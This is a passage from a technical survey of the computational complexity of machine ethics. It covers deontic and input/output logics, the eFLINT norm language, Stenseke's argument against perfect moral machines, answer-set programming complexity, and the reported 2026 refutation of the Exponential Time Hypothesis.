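When the norms depend only on the agent's beliefs in this way, a program can efficiently translate the decision into a weighted MaxSAT problem. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy some formulas and may violate others, but it minimises the total weight of those it violates. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, so there are no running times to compare with the traffic program's.

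### What the basic logic gives up

Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic is deliberately simple when beliefs are left out. Obligations and prohibitions can apply to a single statement, such as "Jones mails the letter", or to another norm, but not to combinations formed with "and", "or" or "if". For example, the logic allows "O mail" but not "O(mail or burn)".

This also avoids Ross's paradox. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it, which a person could apparently meet by burning it. A solver for such a logic has to analyze the content of each obligation to find what else it implies. In the restricted logic, no unconditional obligation or prohibition implies a different one. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove this by constructing a model with one world for every combination of true and false norms and facts. Each combination is consistent,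 so a solver can treat "O mail" as a true-or-false variable with no logical connection to "mail". "O mail" and "F mail" can both be true, so a designer can represent a dilemma without making the theory contradictory.

For each conditional norm of the form "q is obligatory given p", the program adds the formula "if this norm exists and p is true, then O q is true". This formula expresses factual detachment. An ordinary propositional solver can then do the remaining reasoning.

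Jones's case causes no contradiction in this logic. Since he is not going, it follows that he must not say he is coming. An obligation to tell his neighbours he is coming does not follow, because the logic has no deontic detachment. The obligation to go still holds although he violates it, whereas the ASP constraint switches it off. Suppose, for illustration, that the obligation to go has a weight of 3 and the two conditional norms have a weight of 1 each.

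| Decision | Violated norms | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Go and tell the neighbours | None | 0 |
| Go without telling them | Tell them if you go | 1 |
| Stay at home and say nothing | Go | 3 |
| Stay at home but say you are coming | Go; do not tell them if you stay | 4 |

The best decision is to go and tell the neighbours, so minimising the cost makes up for the missing deontic detachment. If Jones cannot go, saying nothing is better than announcing a visit, whatever positive weights the designer chooses. But the weights matter when many norms interact, and enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one.

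The restriction makes some duties awkward to write. For example, if a robot must notify either a nurse or a doctor, its obligation contains an "or". The designer could introduce a new statement, "somebody has been notified", make that obligatory, and add a formula that links it to the two actions. This works, but the designer has more to specify.

Input/output logic offers more freedom. It represents a norm as a condition and a conclusion, both of which can be complex formulas, and uses norms to derive obligations from facts. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) gives the example of a dispute between courts. One norm requires Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to follow the European Court of Justice, while another requires it not to if the European court has exceeded its powers. To handle such conflicts, constrained versions of the logic select the largest sets of norms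 that are consistent with each other and the facts. The table compares how much computation several logics require.

| Logic | Question | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | What follows from these rules and facts? | Polynomial time |
| Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic without beliefs | Is this formula always true? | co-NP-complete |
| Input/output logic without conflict resolution | Does this obligation follow from these norms? | co-NP-complete |
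| Input/output logic with priorities between norms | Does this obligation follow from these norms? | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Standard deontic logic | Is this formula always true? | PSPACE-complete |
| Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic with beliefs | Can this formula be true? | PSPACE-complete, they conjecture |

Sun and Robaldo showed that the main problems of input/output logic are co-NP-hard and lie within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ2p and its complement class, Π2p). Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas then proved, in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023), that deciding whether a conclusion follows is co-NP-complete for the four original logics and four variants for causal reasoning. They also translated each such question into a single propositional formula of polynomial size.

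Giving up complex obligations therefore makes reasoning much less complex than in standard deontic logic, but the simple logic is not in a lower complexity class than basic input/output logic. Leaving conflicts unresolved also reduces the logic's complexity, but Engesser and Ciabattoni pass the conflicts on to the MaxSAT solver, and finding the optimal decision is itself NP-hard. Adding beliefs probably raises the complexity back to that of standard deontic logic, unless the norms meet the conditions for the MaxSAT translation.

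### What practitioners found hard to specify

Fast inference is useful only if somebody can write the norms correctly. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) discusses 11 software systems that use eFLINT, a language for norms from laws, regulations and contracts. In eFLINT, a forbidden action still has its effects, and the program records a violation so that people or other programs can respond to it.

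Speed was not the main obstacle. A Dutch data-sharing platform uses eFLINT to check transactions against privacy law and its own rules, which take up 1,543 lines of code. An ASP-based version of eFLINT took about 0.4 seconds to check the simplest test scenario and 3.7 seconds to check one with 49 statements. An older interpreter took 15 to 19 seconds for most of the same scenarios.

Some of the difficulties come from the law itself. Legislators deliberately leave terms such as "undue delay" vague, so someone has to define them for each application. Someone also has to decide which physical events have legal meaning, such as whether raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid. Van Binsbergen and colleagues stress that such interpretations are subjective and may be disputed in court.

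The language also causes difficulties, because the meaning of a rule about "all" objects of a type depends on how the designer declared the type. Suppose the program has recorded the numbers 1, 3 and 5. If the designer declared that numbers range from 1 to 5, a rule that counts all numbers returns 5. If the designer declared that numbers can be any integer, the same rule returns 3, because the program can count only the recorded ones. Changing a declaration can therefore change a verdict even when the norm stays the same.

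Circular negation was harder to notice. For years, the original interpreter handled it by treating some statements as true even though their rules did not support them. In one example, a bidder becomes the auctioneer if nobody else is, and users could not predict whom the interpreter would choose. The ASP version returns several answer sets or none, which at least alerts the designer to the problem.

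eFLINT also has no explicit way to give one norm priority over another. It treats a prohibition as the absence of a permission, so a designer cannot state that a law permits something while a contract forbids it and then say which prevails. Nor can either version of eFLINT report which rules made a fact true or false, although the people affected by a decision may need exactly this information.

Finally, lawyers cannot yet use the language without help from programmers. They can describe norms in a simpler notation, but a programmer has to complete the code and connect it to the rest of the software. This makes mismatches between the description and the code hard to catch. According to the text of the paper's auction example, each new bid adds 10 to the price, so Bob has to pay 140 for a watch, but the code sets the increment to 20 and gives Bob a duty to pay 180.

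## How far computational complexity limits general moral reasoners

Checking a plan, finding a short reason for a verdict and reasoning about conflicting norms can all be intractable, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Stenseke (2023) surveys many more such results in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

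### The argument against perfect moral machines

The argument has four steps:

1. Moral theories pose computational problems. For example, a theory that tells agents to bring about the best outcome poses the problem of finding the action that does so.
2. A perfect moral machine would solve these problems exactly.
3. Most of them are intractable or even undecidable. If a problem is undecidable, no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs.
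4. Perfect moral machines are therefore impossible.

The first step concerns specific questions posed in a moral theory's own terms, such as which of several plans has the highest total value. Stenseke reasons that a machine with more general moral abilities would have to answer these questions too. If its verdicts always match those of the theory, it has solved the theory's problems, however it works.

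The second step is easier to dispute, because many moral theories require only a permissible action, not the best one. Stenseke replies that someone would then have to justify the line between good enough and not good enough. That is true, but drawing the line is a moral task that takes no computing time. Once a designer has drawn it, checking whether a plan's total reaches it can be very easy, although finding such a plan may still be hard.

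The third step assumes that P and NP differ and that the extended Church–Turing thesis is true. Most computer scientists accept both assumptions. The thesis is that no physical computer is more than polynomially faster than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. According to the published conclusion, the argument holds if this thesis is false. This must be a slip, since a radically faster kind of computer would weaken the argument.

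### What the theories ask a machine to compute

Stenseke begins with a consequentialist agent that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly gives the value of any plan. The agent only has to ask about each plan and remember the best. The table shows how many plans there are if no plan repeats an action.

| Available actions | One action | Up to two, in order | Any number, ignoring order | Any number, in order |
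|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

If the values of plans follow no pattern, an exact method has to ask about every plan, because any plan it skipped might be the best. This holds even if P equals NP. But if the value of a plan is just the sum of the values of its actions, the agent can ask about each action once and pick every action with a positive value.

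Stenseke illustrates the difference with a salad bar, where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple each taste good but are horrible together. Someone who could imagine a billion salads per second would need 13 days to find the best combination of 50 ingredients. Stenseke writes that 60 ingredients would take 37 billion years, but the correct figure is about 37 years.

Real agents have no oracle and must predict what their actions will do. They must also take other people into account and learn from experience. These are some of the main results:

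| Theory | Problem | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Compute an exact probability in a Bayesian network | NP-hard |
| Consequentialism | Find the best policy with incomplete information, for a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Consequentialism | The same, with no final step | Undecidable |
| Deontology | Apply the Golden Rule to known preferences | Polynomial time |
| Deontology | Find an equilibrium that gives everyone at least a set payoff | NP-complete |
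| Deontology | Find any correlated equilibrium | Polynomial time for many kinds of game |
| Virtue ethics | Learn a rule of the form "all of these features, or all of those" | NP-hard |

A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows which events affect the probability of which others. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the railway staff are stressed and whether a runaway trolley will hit five people. Computing a probability is easy with eight variables, but in general it is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to a guaranteed accuracy. If the variables form a chain, the time grows only as nv², where n is the number of variables and v is the number of values each can take. A designer can force a network into this shape, but its predictions may then be wrong.

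Incomplete information makes moral reasoning even harder to compute. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get into mischief. Finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is an instance of a problem that is PSPACE-hard even to approximate.

For deontology, the complexity depends heavily on what the rules require. A machine that stores the right response to every situation can look it up almost instantly, but somebody has to supply all those responses. Stenseke also considers the Golden Rule. If an agent checks each action against its own preferences, n actions and p preferences require n × p checks. Under this version, a judge could not send anyone to prison, because the judge would not want to be imprisoned. If the agent instead considers the preferences of o other people, it needs n × p × o checks. With 10 actions,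 20 preferences and 1,000 people, that is 200,000 checks, which a computer can do easily, so the main difficulty is finding out what everyone prefers.

Finding rules that would be good for everyone to follow is harder. Stenseke models such rules as equilibria, combinations of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In a correlated equilibrium, people coordinate through signals such as traffic lights. Finding some correlated equilibrium is often easy, but finding the one with the highest total payoff is usually NP-hard. These results apply best to theories that base morality on mutual advantage. They are less relevant to Kant's formula of universal law as Olson and Singh formalise it, because their programs check for a contradiction rather than search for the most beneficial rule.

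Stenseke also suggests that moral language itself may be undecidable, since people disagree about what moral words mean. Stenseke supports this with Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. But disagreement does not make a question undecidable. Even if two people define "cruel" differently, a program may be able to apply either definition easily.

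Virtue ethics is about character, which is hard to state as a computational problem, so Stenseke examines only the ability to learn. One standard result gives a number of examples that is enough to learn a rule:

n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of rules the learner considers, ε is the highest error rate allowed on new cases, and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding that rate. Suppose a learner judges actions by ten yes-or-no features, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If it considers only rules that require some features to be present and others to be absent, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules and 140 examples are enough. If it considers every possible way of sorting the 1,024 combinations of features, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules and the formula gives 7,128 examples, far more than the number of combinations.

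Restricting the rules therefore makes learning much easier, but the right rule may not be among those that remain. Mode declarations in inductive logic programming involve the same trade-off. Even with enough examples, finding a rule that fits them can be NP-hard, as the last row of the table shows.

### What the logic itself adds

Applying even a simple moral theory can take a lot of computation, depending on the language in which a designer writes it. For normal programs, which have a single statement in the head of each rule, deciding whether an answer set exists is NP-complete, a result that *Logic programs with propositional connectives and aggregates* (2008) credits to Marek and Truszczyński. Disjunctive programs can also contain rules such as "tell the nurse or tell the doctor, if the patient refuses", and Eiter and Gottlob proved in 1993 that these rules make the problem Σ2p-hard.

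Disjunctive programs are harder to reason with than normal ones because a guessed answer set is harder to check. For a normal program, the solver builds the smallest set of conclusions step by step and compares it with the guess. A disjunctive program can have several minimal sets, so the solver must check that no smaller subset of the guess also satisfies the rules, which is a co-NP problem. According to *Backdoors to Normality for Disjunctive Logic Programs* (2013), deciding whether a statement holds in at least one answer set of such a program is Σ2p-complete. Deciding whether it holds in all of them is complete for the complementary class, Π2p.

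Abduction, which the trolley programs used to consider possible decisions, can be hard even when deriving a verdict is easy. Suppose a solver may assume any of x, y and z, and has to explain "goal":

```
clause1 :- x.
clause1 :- y.
clause1 :- not z.
clause2 :- not x.
clause2 :- z.
goal :- clause1, clause2.
```

The first three rules express "x or y or not z", and the next two express "not x or z". The solver can explain the goal exactly when some choice of values makes both clauses true. A designer can translate any 3SAT formula this way, and once the assumptions are fixed, the solver can derive everything that follows from them in time proportional to the program's length. Abduction is therefore NP-complete even for programs without circular negation. If the program has circular negation and the goal must hold in every answer set, the problem becomes Σ2p-complete, because the circular rules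 can produce answer sets for every combination of values of further variables.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation also requires a search. A program tests whether the outcome disappears without the event, and in the definition's simplest version it may hold any selection of the other facts fixed during the test. With n other facts, there are 2ⁿ selections. Suppose event A switches on n further events, and the outcome occurs if A occurs or if a certain formula about those events is false. Removing A switches off all the further events except those held fixed. A is then a cause exactly when some selection makes the formula true, so a program that recognises causes can also solve 3SAT.

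| Question | Worst case | Source or proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does a normal program have an answer set? | NP-complete | Marek and Truszczyński |
| Does a disjunctive program have an answer set? | Σ2p-complete | Eiter and Gottlob |
| Can some assumptions explain a conclusion, without circular negation? | NP-complete | Translation from 3SAT |
| Can some assumptions make a conclusion hold in every answer set of a normal program? | Σ2p-complete | Translation with circular rules |
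| Is one event a but-for cause? | Polynomial time | One simulation without the event |
| Is one event a cause under the simplest Halpern–Pearl definition? | NP-complete | Translation from 3SAT |

All these results apply to ground programs, and grounding can itself be the main obstacle. Take a privacy rule for a care home. It says that a resident is exposed if somebody who knows their secret might tell a second person, who might tell an outsider:

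```
exposed(P) :- knows(C,P), tells(C,D), tells(D,E), outsider(E).
```

If there are 100 people and any of them might know or tell anything, this single rule, with its four variables, has 100⁴ = 100 million instances. The computer may run out of memory before the solver begins. A designer can avoid this by splitting the rule:

```
tells_outsider(D) :- tells(D,E), outsider(E).
leaks(C) :- tells(C,D), tells_outsider(D).
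exposed(P) :- knows(C,P), leaks(C).
```

These rules give the same verdicts, but each has only two variables, so together they have at most 30,000 instances. Not every rule can be split this way. If a designer limits every rule to, for example, three variables, the ground program grows at most with the cube of the number of constants. Without such a limit, it can grow exponentially, and deciding whether a normal program with variables has an answer set is NEXP-complete.

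### How much the worst case matters

An intractable problem may still be solvable, but no algorithm solves it both correctly and quickly in every case, so a machine that solves a PSPACE-complete problem may take too long. Only the undecidable problems rule out a perfect machine however much time it has. The undecidable problem about policies arises because the agent has to plan for an endless future.

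Small cases are often easy. A robot with four actions has only 64 ordered plans to compare. Larger cases can be easy too if the difficulty comes from one small part of the input. For example, if checking a plan takes 2ᵏ × n steps, where k is the number of actions that could cause a particular harm and n is the length of the plan, a plan with k = 10 and n = 1,000 takes about a million steps.

Keeping one feature small is not always enough, however. *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* (2013) considers disjunctive programs in which only a few statements are "contingent", meaning an answer set could include them or leave them out. With k contingent statements, a solver has at most 2ᵏ candidates to check. But each check is still a co-NP problem, so the difficulty falls by only one level.

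Hard cases may also be rare, although they need not look unusual. In Benninger's Sokoban puzzles, a single unavoidable train crash was enough to create a hard case. How often a care robot or a car would meet something similar depends on its surroundings, and complexity classes don't measure that.

Approximation works better for utilitarian theories than for those with strict prohibitions. A utilitarian may accept a plan whose total is within 1% of the best, although this could mean saving 9,900 people when it was possible to save 10,000. But if a theory prohibits using somebody's death as a means, a plan that does so is impermissible even if the program checked 99% of the combinations and found no violation. For some problems in the survey, including the one about babysitters, even finding a good approximation is intractable.

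People face these limits too. Nobody compares 10¹⁸ plans before helping a neighbour, and few would conclude that human morality is impossible. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that machines must be worse moral reasoners than people. It does give a reason to doubt any designer's promise that a machine's verdicts will always be both exact and quick.

### The moral tractability thesis

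Stenseke turns this shared limit into a thesis about morality in general. According to the moral tractability thesis, computational tractability constrains moral behaviour, moral problem-solving and moral thinking. The formal version allows running times such as 2ᵏ × n, as long as k stays small. Stenseke proposes several uses for it:

- If a moral theory is meant to guide action, the computations it requires should be feasible for the agents it addresses.
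- If someone acts wrongly, the thesis can help to determine whether they lacked the time, knowledge or memory to do better.
- Psychologists can use it to rule out theories of moral thinking that would require the brain to solve intractable problems.

The first use is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Many utilitarians would accept this principle but deny that it affects their theory, because they distinguish what makes an action right from how people should decide, and recommend simple rules for everyday decisions. On this view, the thesis constrains the rules but not the theory. Stenseke allows for this by restricting the requirement to theories that aim to guide action.

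It is doubtful that complexity results can excuse people's moral mistakes. Complexity classes describe how the computation a problem requires grows with the size of its input, while blame concerns a single decision. For example, the PSPACE-completeness of utilitarian planning does not excuse a doctor who picks the worst of three treatments. An excuse would require knowing how much computation that particular decision took and how much the doctor could do, and no one can currently measure either. Stenseke concedes that the consequences for human morality rest on speculative assumptions.

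### Timing three ethical algorithms

*Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, a 2022 workshop paper by Stenseke and Balkenius, reports a small experiment that directly compares how much computation different strategies take. The simulated world has ten situations. Each offers several actions, and each action has a consequence with a random whole-number value between −40 and +40. An agent learns these values only by trying the actions. It makes 300 decisions, and Stenseke and Balkenius count the steps the algorithm takes for each one.

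| Algorithm | What it does | Values it settles on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConsExplore | Tries every action, then compares all the results each time and picks the best | The best available | Highest |
| ConsExploit | Repeats the first action it finds with a positive value | Satisfactory | Much lower than ConsExplore |
| ConsExploreDeo | Tries every action, then saves the best one as a rule for that situation | The best available | 1/20 of ConsExplore |

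All three algorithms approached their final average after about 100 decisions. Stenseke and Balkenius interpret the third as a hybrid of consequentialism and deontology. They take its result as evidence that rules can reduce the computation needed to work out consequences.

The third algorithm does save computation, by storing an answer and looking it up later, much as tabling does in the trolley programs. This saving has little to do with deontology, because every rule the algorithm stores comes from comparing consequences. The fraction 1/20 also depends on the set-up. If each situation offered more actions, ConsExplore would have more results to compare, while looking up a rule would take the same amount of computation.

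The method works because the same ten situations keep recurring and their values never change. If a stored action later became harmful, the third algorithm as printed would keep choosing it. Both exploring algorithms must perform every action once to learn its value, including those worth −40, which would be unacceptable for a surgical robot. The experiment used no logic programs and counted steps instead of seconds, so it does not show how systems that derive verdicts from formulas would compare.

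### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, researchers could use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to make a stronger claim about many of these problems. Under this hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The proof that checking do-no-harm is co-NP-complete turns a formula into a plan that is not much longer, so if 3SAT needed exponential time, checking such plans would too.

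That inference has lost its premise. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), describes an algorithm from OpenAI that solves 3SAT for a formula with n variables and m clauses in time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation followed within a month.

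The refutation shows that problems can lie between polynomial and exponential time. Stenseke describes intractable problems as those whose running time grows exponentially or faster, a description that may no longer fit NP-complete problems. But the new bound offers no practical speed-up. If one ignores the constant hidden by the O and uses base-2 logarithms, the exponent at 65,536 variables is exactly n, so the bound is no better than trying all 2ⁿ choices. At 2⁶⁴ variables, the exponent is still 0.75n.

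The completeness results are unaffected, because they concern efficient translations between problems, not the exact time each problem takes. A faster algorithm for 3SAT also does not automatically speed up every problem that translates into it, because the translation may produce a formula with many more variables than the original problem had choices.

To check do-no-harm directly for a plan with 20 steps in a world with 50 facts, a program simulates at most 2²⁰ subplans. A straightforward translation into a formula has a variable for each choice to keep or skip a step and for each fact after each step, which makes 20 + 20 × 50 = 1,020 variables. The bound for 3SAT depends on all 1,020 variables, not only the 20 that represent choices. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the plan's length, a plan with n steps produces about n² variables, and for long plans the 3SAT bound is far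 worse than the 2ⁿ bound for direct checking.

Fortnow likewise notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total, or for the Traveling Salesman problem. The best algorithms for these problems still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps, respectively. Stenseke also cites Subset Sum to show that choosing the best salad is NP-hard.

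Whether P equals NP remains open. The Computational Complexity post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) compares the reasons for believing that they differ with the reasons people had for believing narrower hypotheses. In each case, many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. For P and NP, the post presents a further reason as more compelling, namely that a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP. No comparable theorem supported the hypothesis about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and researchers refuted that hypothesis in October.

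If P equals NP, the problems in this section that are complete for NP, co-NP or Σ2p can be solved in polynomial time. A program could then, in theory, check do-no-harm and double effect efficiently. The undecidable problems would remain undecidable, and utilitarian planning might still be intractable because PSPACE could be larger than P.
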